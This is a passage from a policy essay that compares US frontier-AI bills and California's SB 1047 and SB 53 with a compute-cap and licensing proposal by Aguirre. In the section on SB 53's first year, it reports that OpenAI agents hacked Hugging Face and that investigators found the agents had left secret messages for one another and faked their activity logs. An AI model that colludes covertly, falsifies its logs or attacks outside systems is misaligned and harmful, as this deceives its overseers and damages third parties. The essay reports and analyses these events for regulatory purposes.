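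The signatories and the White House disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The administration's case, and a president's power to ask

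The administration argues in its orders that the United States leads in AI because it has talented people and refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It grants that advanced AI raises new national security concerns, but wants to handle them with industry and get the best technology deployed quickly.

Critics in Congress reply that self-policing has already failed elsewhere. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to social media, where Congress left the companies to regulate themselves. The critics' case gained support on the day of the accord, when the New York Times reported, as Basu notes, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one the accord describes would be of little use if executives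 ignored it in the same way.

Aguirre's plan also begins with a voluntary step, in which the president asks companies to pause any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The accord is some evidence that this could work, since a president got the heads of rival companies to sign the same text. But agreeing to an audit is much easier than giving up a training run, and the accord limits neither the size of a model nor its speed. Even its moral force applies only to the six signatories, while Aguirre's request would go to many more companies. Nvidia signed, and a company like it would be central to his hardware scheme, but none of the four layers deals with chips.

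The disagreement is over how much a lead in AI matters. A pause by US companies alone looks reckless if the danger is that China will win the race, but who wins matters much less if nobody can control the resulting system. Aguirre's threat to lift the pause if other countries refuse to join is meant to address the worry about China, but US companies would still have to wait during the talks. A pause at his proposed cap would have canceled little in March 2025, but now it might stop Anthropic's next model.

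### Four bills in Congress

Congress has passed none of the bills that would replace these voluntary arrangements. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals for frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is much closer to Aguirre's aim.

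**The FRONTIER Act** began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that overriding state laws made it do more harm than good. In July the sponsors introduced its core as a separate bill. According to Policy Gradients, that version would still have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan has since revised it.

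The bill's duties depend on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. In the June draft, a company was a "frontier developer" only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If the bill keeps that test, a well-funded lab with no revenue would be exempt, however much compute it used. Aguirre's thresholds would not exempt a lab for lacking revenue.

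The July version let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, which goes further than the EU's powers over the European market. But Trahan's revision sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would get its model blocked. None of the duties that Ripon Advance lists would compensate victims.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement makes it the closest of the four to Aguirre's licensing, though Aguirre wants the first approval earlier, before anyone trains an AGI. A rule about release also wouldn't cover a model that a lab keeps for its own use, like the main model in the attack on Hugging Face.

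**The SAFE AI Act** is still an outline, published in November by two Democrats and a Republican. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports for frontier AI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The government would have to recognize the danger in time to use that power, whereas Aguirre's top license requires the developer to show beforehand that the risk is acceptably low.

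This proposal does the most about liability. Transformer reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could presumably sue under such a rule, though not under the EU's Product Liability Directive. If victims didn't have to prove carelessness, the rule would come close to the strict liability Aguirre proposes, though he also wants liability to be joint and several.

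The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These limits are the closest any of the three bills comes to Aguirre's caps, but they would control the speed of progress, while his caps are meant to stop it at a certain level until countries agree to go further. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fifteenfold in that time.

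**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The law itself would prohibit these systems, so the government would not need to block models one by one. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

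Aguirre tries to reach a similar result with a numerical limit on computation. The bill's list of traits won't go out of date as algorithms improve, as a numerical limit can, but people can argue about whether a system has those traits. Reason magazine has already objected that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Aguirre's plan would leave most of today's systems alone and would allow AGI if the developer could meet the conditions for a license.

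Set against Aguirre's four measures, the bills look like this:

| Bill | Compute reporting | Compute caps | Strict liability | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Reports on risks and incidents; no compute report known | None known | None known | No general license, but the government could block a model |
| MONITOR Act | None known | None known | None known | Approval before release |
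| SAFE AI Act | Incident reports; no compute report known | No compute cap known, but possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Liability for unintended actions; unclear whether strict | Emergency power to stop a model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None known | Ban based on a system's traits | None known | Prohibition instead of a license |

All four bills have very little time left, because any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress. Casar has already named a narrower ban as a priority for that Congress, on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

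## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

While Congress debates, states have passed binding rules for frontier AI, starting with California. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and its milder successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Aguirre's essay appeared between the veto and the signing, so it discusses only SB 1047.

### Which models SB 1047 covered

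Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "covered model" had to take more than 10^26 operations to train, the same figure used in Biden's 2023 order, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

SB 1047's $100 million cost floor could easily have decided whether a model was covered. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours at full speed. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, that costs $56 million, and the model is not covered. But chips rarely run at full speed, and at 40% of it the same run costs $139 million, so the model is covered. Aguirre cites a study which found that the price of a given computing performance falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, the same run a year later would cost $97 million and the bill would not apply, even before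 inflation adjustments raised the floor.

Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. The EU's one-third rule gives almost the same threshold for an original model trained with exactly 10^26 operations. A model fine-tuned with fewer than 3×10^25 operations could count as a "derivative", for which the original developer still had to take care. Read literally, though, the definition of "derivative" seems to exclude copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, even if the fine-tuning removed the safeguards.

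### What the developer had to do

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make a full shutdown possible, and write a safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to describe the tests for dangerous capabilities and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail that an outsider could check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted version.

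The bill's central duty was to take reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a largely unsupervised model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

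SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed such a risk, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. The restriction on use would have applied inside the lab, so a company would have had to assess an unreleased model before using it for its own research. Whether the EU AI Act covers this kind of internal use is still disputed.

From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to shut off the machines those customers were using.

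SB 1047 would not have required developers to get the state's permission to train or release a model, but it would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Aguirre also calls for injunctions.

### Who pays when a careful developer's model causes a catastrophe?

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the attorney general could have held developers liable if models they controlled caused harm. SB 1047's text is narrower, because the attorney general would have had to prove a violation of the bill, not just harm.

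Reasonable care is a fault standard, so a developer that did what a sensible developer would have done is not liable, however bad the outcome. SB 1047 listed four considerations: the quality of the protocol, whether the company followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company investigated the risks. Comparison with other developers is a weak test because a poor protocol looks normal if the whole industry's protocols are poor. Strict liability doesn't require that comparison, since the developer is liable regardless of how much care it took.

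Suppose a company spends $300 million on computing to train a model using 3×10^26 operations. It writes a good safety protocol, follows it, passes its audits and releases the model. A customer then uses the model as an agent, and the agent attacks a power grid without anyone asking it to. The attack kills sixty people and causes $2 billion in damage.

**Under SB 1047**, the company would probably pay nothing. The attorney general could argue that the company should never have released the model because the risk was unreasonable, but good tests and clean audits would make that hard to prove. Victims could still sue under other laws, but would often have to prove carelessness or a defect. If the company had been careless, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, here $30 million, as well as monetary and punitive damages. The limit would rise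 to 30% for a later violation.

**Under SB 53**, the company has to report the incident but owes nothing for the harm. Even a careless company faces a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, only if it breaks one of the law's specific rules, for instance by ignoring its own safety framework or hiding the incident. Victims again have to rely on other laws.

Under Aguirre's rule, the developer pays for all the damage if the model is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. It can't use the compute safe harbor, because 3×10^26 FLOP is over the limit. Victims could also recover the full $2 billion from a company that hosted the model, which would then have to pursue the developer for its share. If an agency or accredited auditor had approved a safety case guaranteeing that the model was safe and controllable, liability would depend on fault again, and the careful developer would pay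 nothing, as under SB 1047.

A careful developer can avoid liability under the essay's proposal too, but only if someone outside the company agrees beforehand that the model is safe. Under SB 1047, a court would have judged the developer's care afterwards. Strict liability also has a practical limit, because a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets.

### Newsom's veto and the size threshold

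Newsom mainly objected that the bill selected models by cost and computation instead of by their actual risks. He argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of where a system was used, so a large model would face strict standards even when it performed the most basic functions.

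Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. Eight California members of Congress had written to him that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber).

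Aguirre calls SB 1047 "quite low-touch" and says that most AI companies opposed it, publicly or privately. He cites this as an example of how companies favor reasonable regulation in general but nearly always oppose any particular rule. "Low-touch" is fair compared with his own plan, since the bill had no compute cap, license or strict liability, but a company facing yearly audits and possible punitive damages might have disagreed.

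The bill's sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). One sponsor, Economic Security California Action, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto forfeited the country's most promising opportunity for responsible guardrails.

SB 1047 partly addressed Newsom's objection. From 2027, a state agency would have updated both compute thresholds every year so that they applied to models posing a significant risk. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million floor, so it could never have covered a biology model that cost $5 million to train. Newsom was right about that gap, but his veto also left large models without rules. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. In its findings,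 the legislature concedes that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need another law.

Aguirre agrees that compute is a blunt measure, and his tiers also consider autonomy, generality and intelligence. A small, cheap model that was strong in all three would need a license. This addresses Newsom's concern about small models when they are broadly capable, but it does less about the specialized ones he mentioned, because a narrow model can avoid both the top license and strict liability. Aguirre's compute safe harbor has a similar flaw, since small models can qualify for it however capable they are.

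### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener used their recommendations to expand SB 53, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies to manage the risks because they know the most about their models, but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check and use for later rules.

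The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework explains how the company tests for catastrophic risk, secures unreleased models, and manages the risks of using models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

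Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Reports from smaller developers need to include little more than the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

The law doesn't prescribe particular standards for these documents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company can be penalized for breaking its framework, which gives it an incentive to promise less. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute has warned that many frontier companies are quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

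Most of SB 1047's stronger provisions are gone.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | None; a large developer must follow its own framework |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even if the incident only raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, for a short list of incidents; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
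| What the attorney general can recover | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Customer checks by cluster operators | Required | Not required |
| Changing the compute threshold | A state agency, by regulation | The legislature, after advice from a state department |

Some of these cuts came late. A July 2025 California State Assembly analysis still describes a requirement for yearly outside audits. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

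A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just counts as large, whereas the EU could fine the same company 3%. The penalties section names only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents, but they face no civil penalty under that section if they don't.

Whistleblower protection also became narrower. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The amendments also removed contractors, whom SB 1047 would have protected. Winshell (2025) calls the protections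 an illusion in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, but that seems too harsh, since they do cover safety staff.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, with safety frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)).

### The first year

The law's first serious test was the July attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not have to report it. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a State Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The law also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta that came to light afterwards.

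SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face attack caused none of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

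This last kind comes closer to what happened. Investigators from the research nonprofit METR found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The agents were being tested at the time, but it was a hacking test, arguably not designed to provoke deception. The state would still have had to find that the catastrophic risk was materially higher. Its officials evidently did not read the law that way, and a spokesperson said SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

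Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right if the models were large and expensive enough. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, provided this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The EU AI Act also covered the attack, as Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

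Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI argues that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. Such audits might matter because OpenAI let the outside researchers investigate voluntarily and limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. An SB 1047 auditor would have had a legal right to the relevant documents. But the audit was a yearly compliance check, so it might have come months after the attack.

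At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. The state does not appear to have imposed a penalty under the law.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had also paused some internal work on its coming model Astra until it had stronger security controls, because Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026). The legislature does not seem to have closed the reporting gap this year. Newsom's deadline for signing bills passed on 30 September (WilmerHale, 2026, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*), and in November Singer and colleagues still wrote that California needs to ensure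 adequate reporting of serious incidents.

On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the attack (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). SB 53 leaves other state laws in force, and Bonta can use several of them. While investigating the attack in September, he mentioned consumer protection, data security and privacy law, according to a Politico report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI had also made binding security commitments to him in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring.

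### What if leading models use less than 10^26 operations?

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. The law still covers the company, because a single training run above that threshold makes it a frontier developer. But the main duties apply only to frontier models, meaning those trained above the threshold. If a company trains one model with 3×10^26 operations and a better one with 8×10^25, it must publish a transparency report for the first but not the second. The law only encourages it to report incidents involving the second.

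The whistleblower rules are broader. They protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, including those below the threshold.

The rule for counting computation widens coverage a little by adding fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the original training run. A model with 7×10^25 operations of initial training and 4×10^25 of reinforcement learning reaches 1.1×10^26 and is a frontier model. However, Anthropic's figures already include reinforcement learning, so the rule is unlikely to bring many of its models back within the definition.

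SB 53's rule also does not mention the computation used to generate synthetic data. If a company uses a model above the threshold to train a smaller one, SB 53 appears to count only the smaller model's training, whereas Aguirre would count both. The larger model would still be a frontier model, so a large developer's framework would have to address its internal use.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. It has to consider thresholds used elsewhere, which could lead it to recommend the EU's 10^25. It must also favor definitions that a company can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. Companies can apply a compute threshold before training because they plan their runs in advance, but outsiders have trouble verifying compute and have been overestimating Anthropic's figures.

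Under SB 53, the department can only advise on the compute threshold, and the legislature has to pass a new bill to change it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change it by regulation. Even if the legislature passed a bill in 2027, the new definition would normally not take effect until January 2028.
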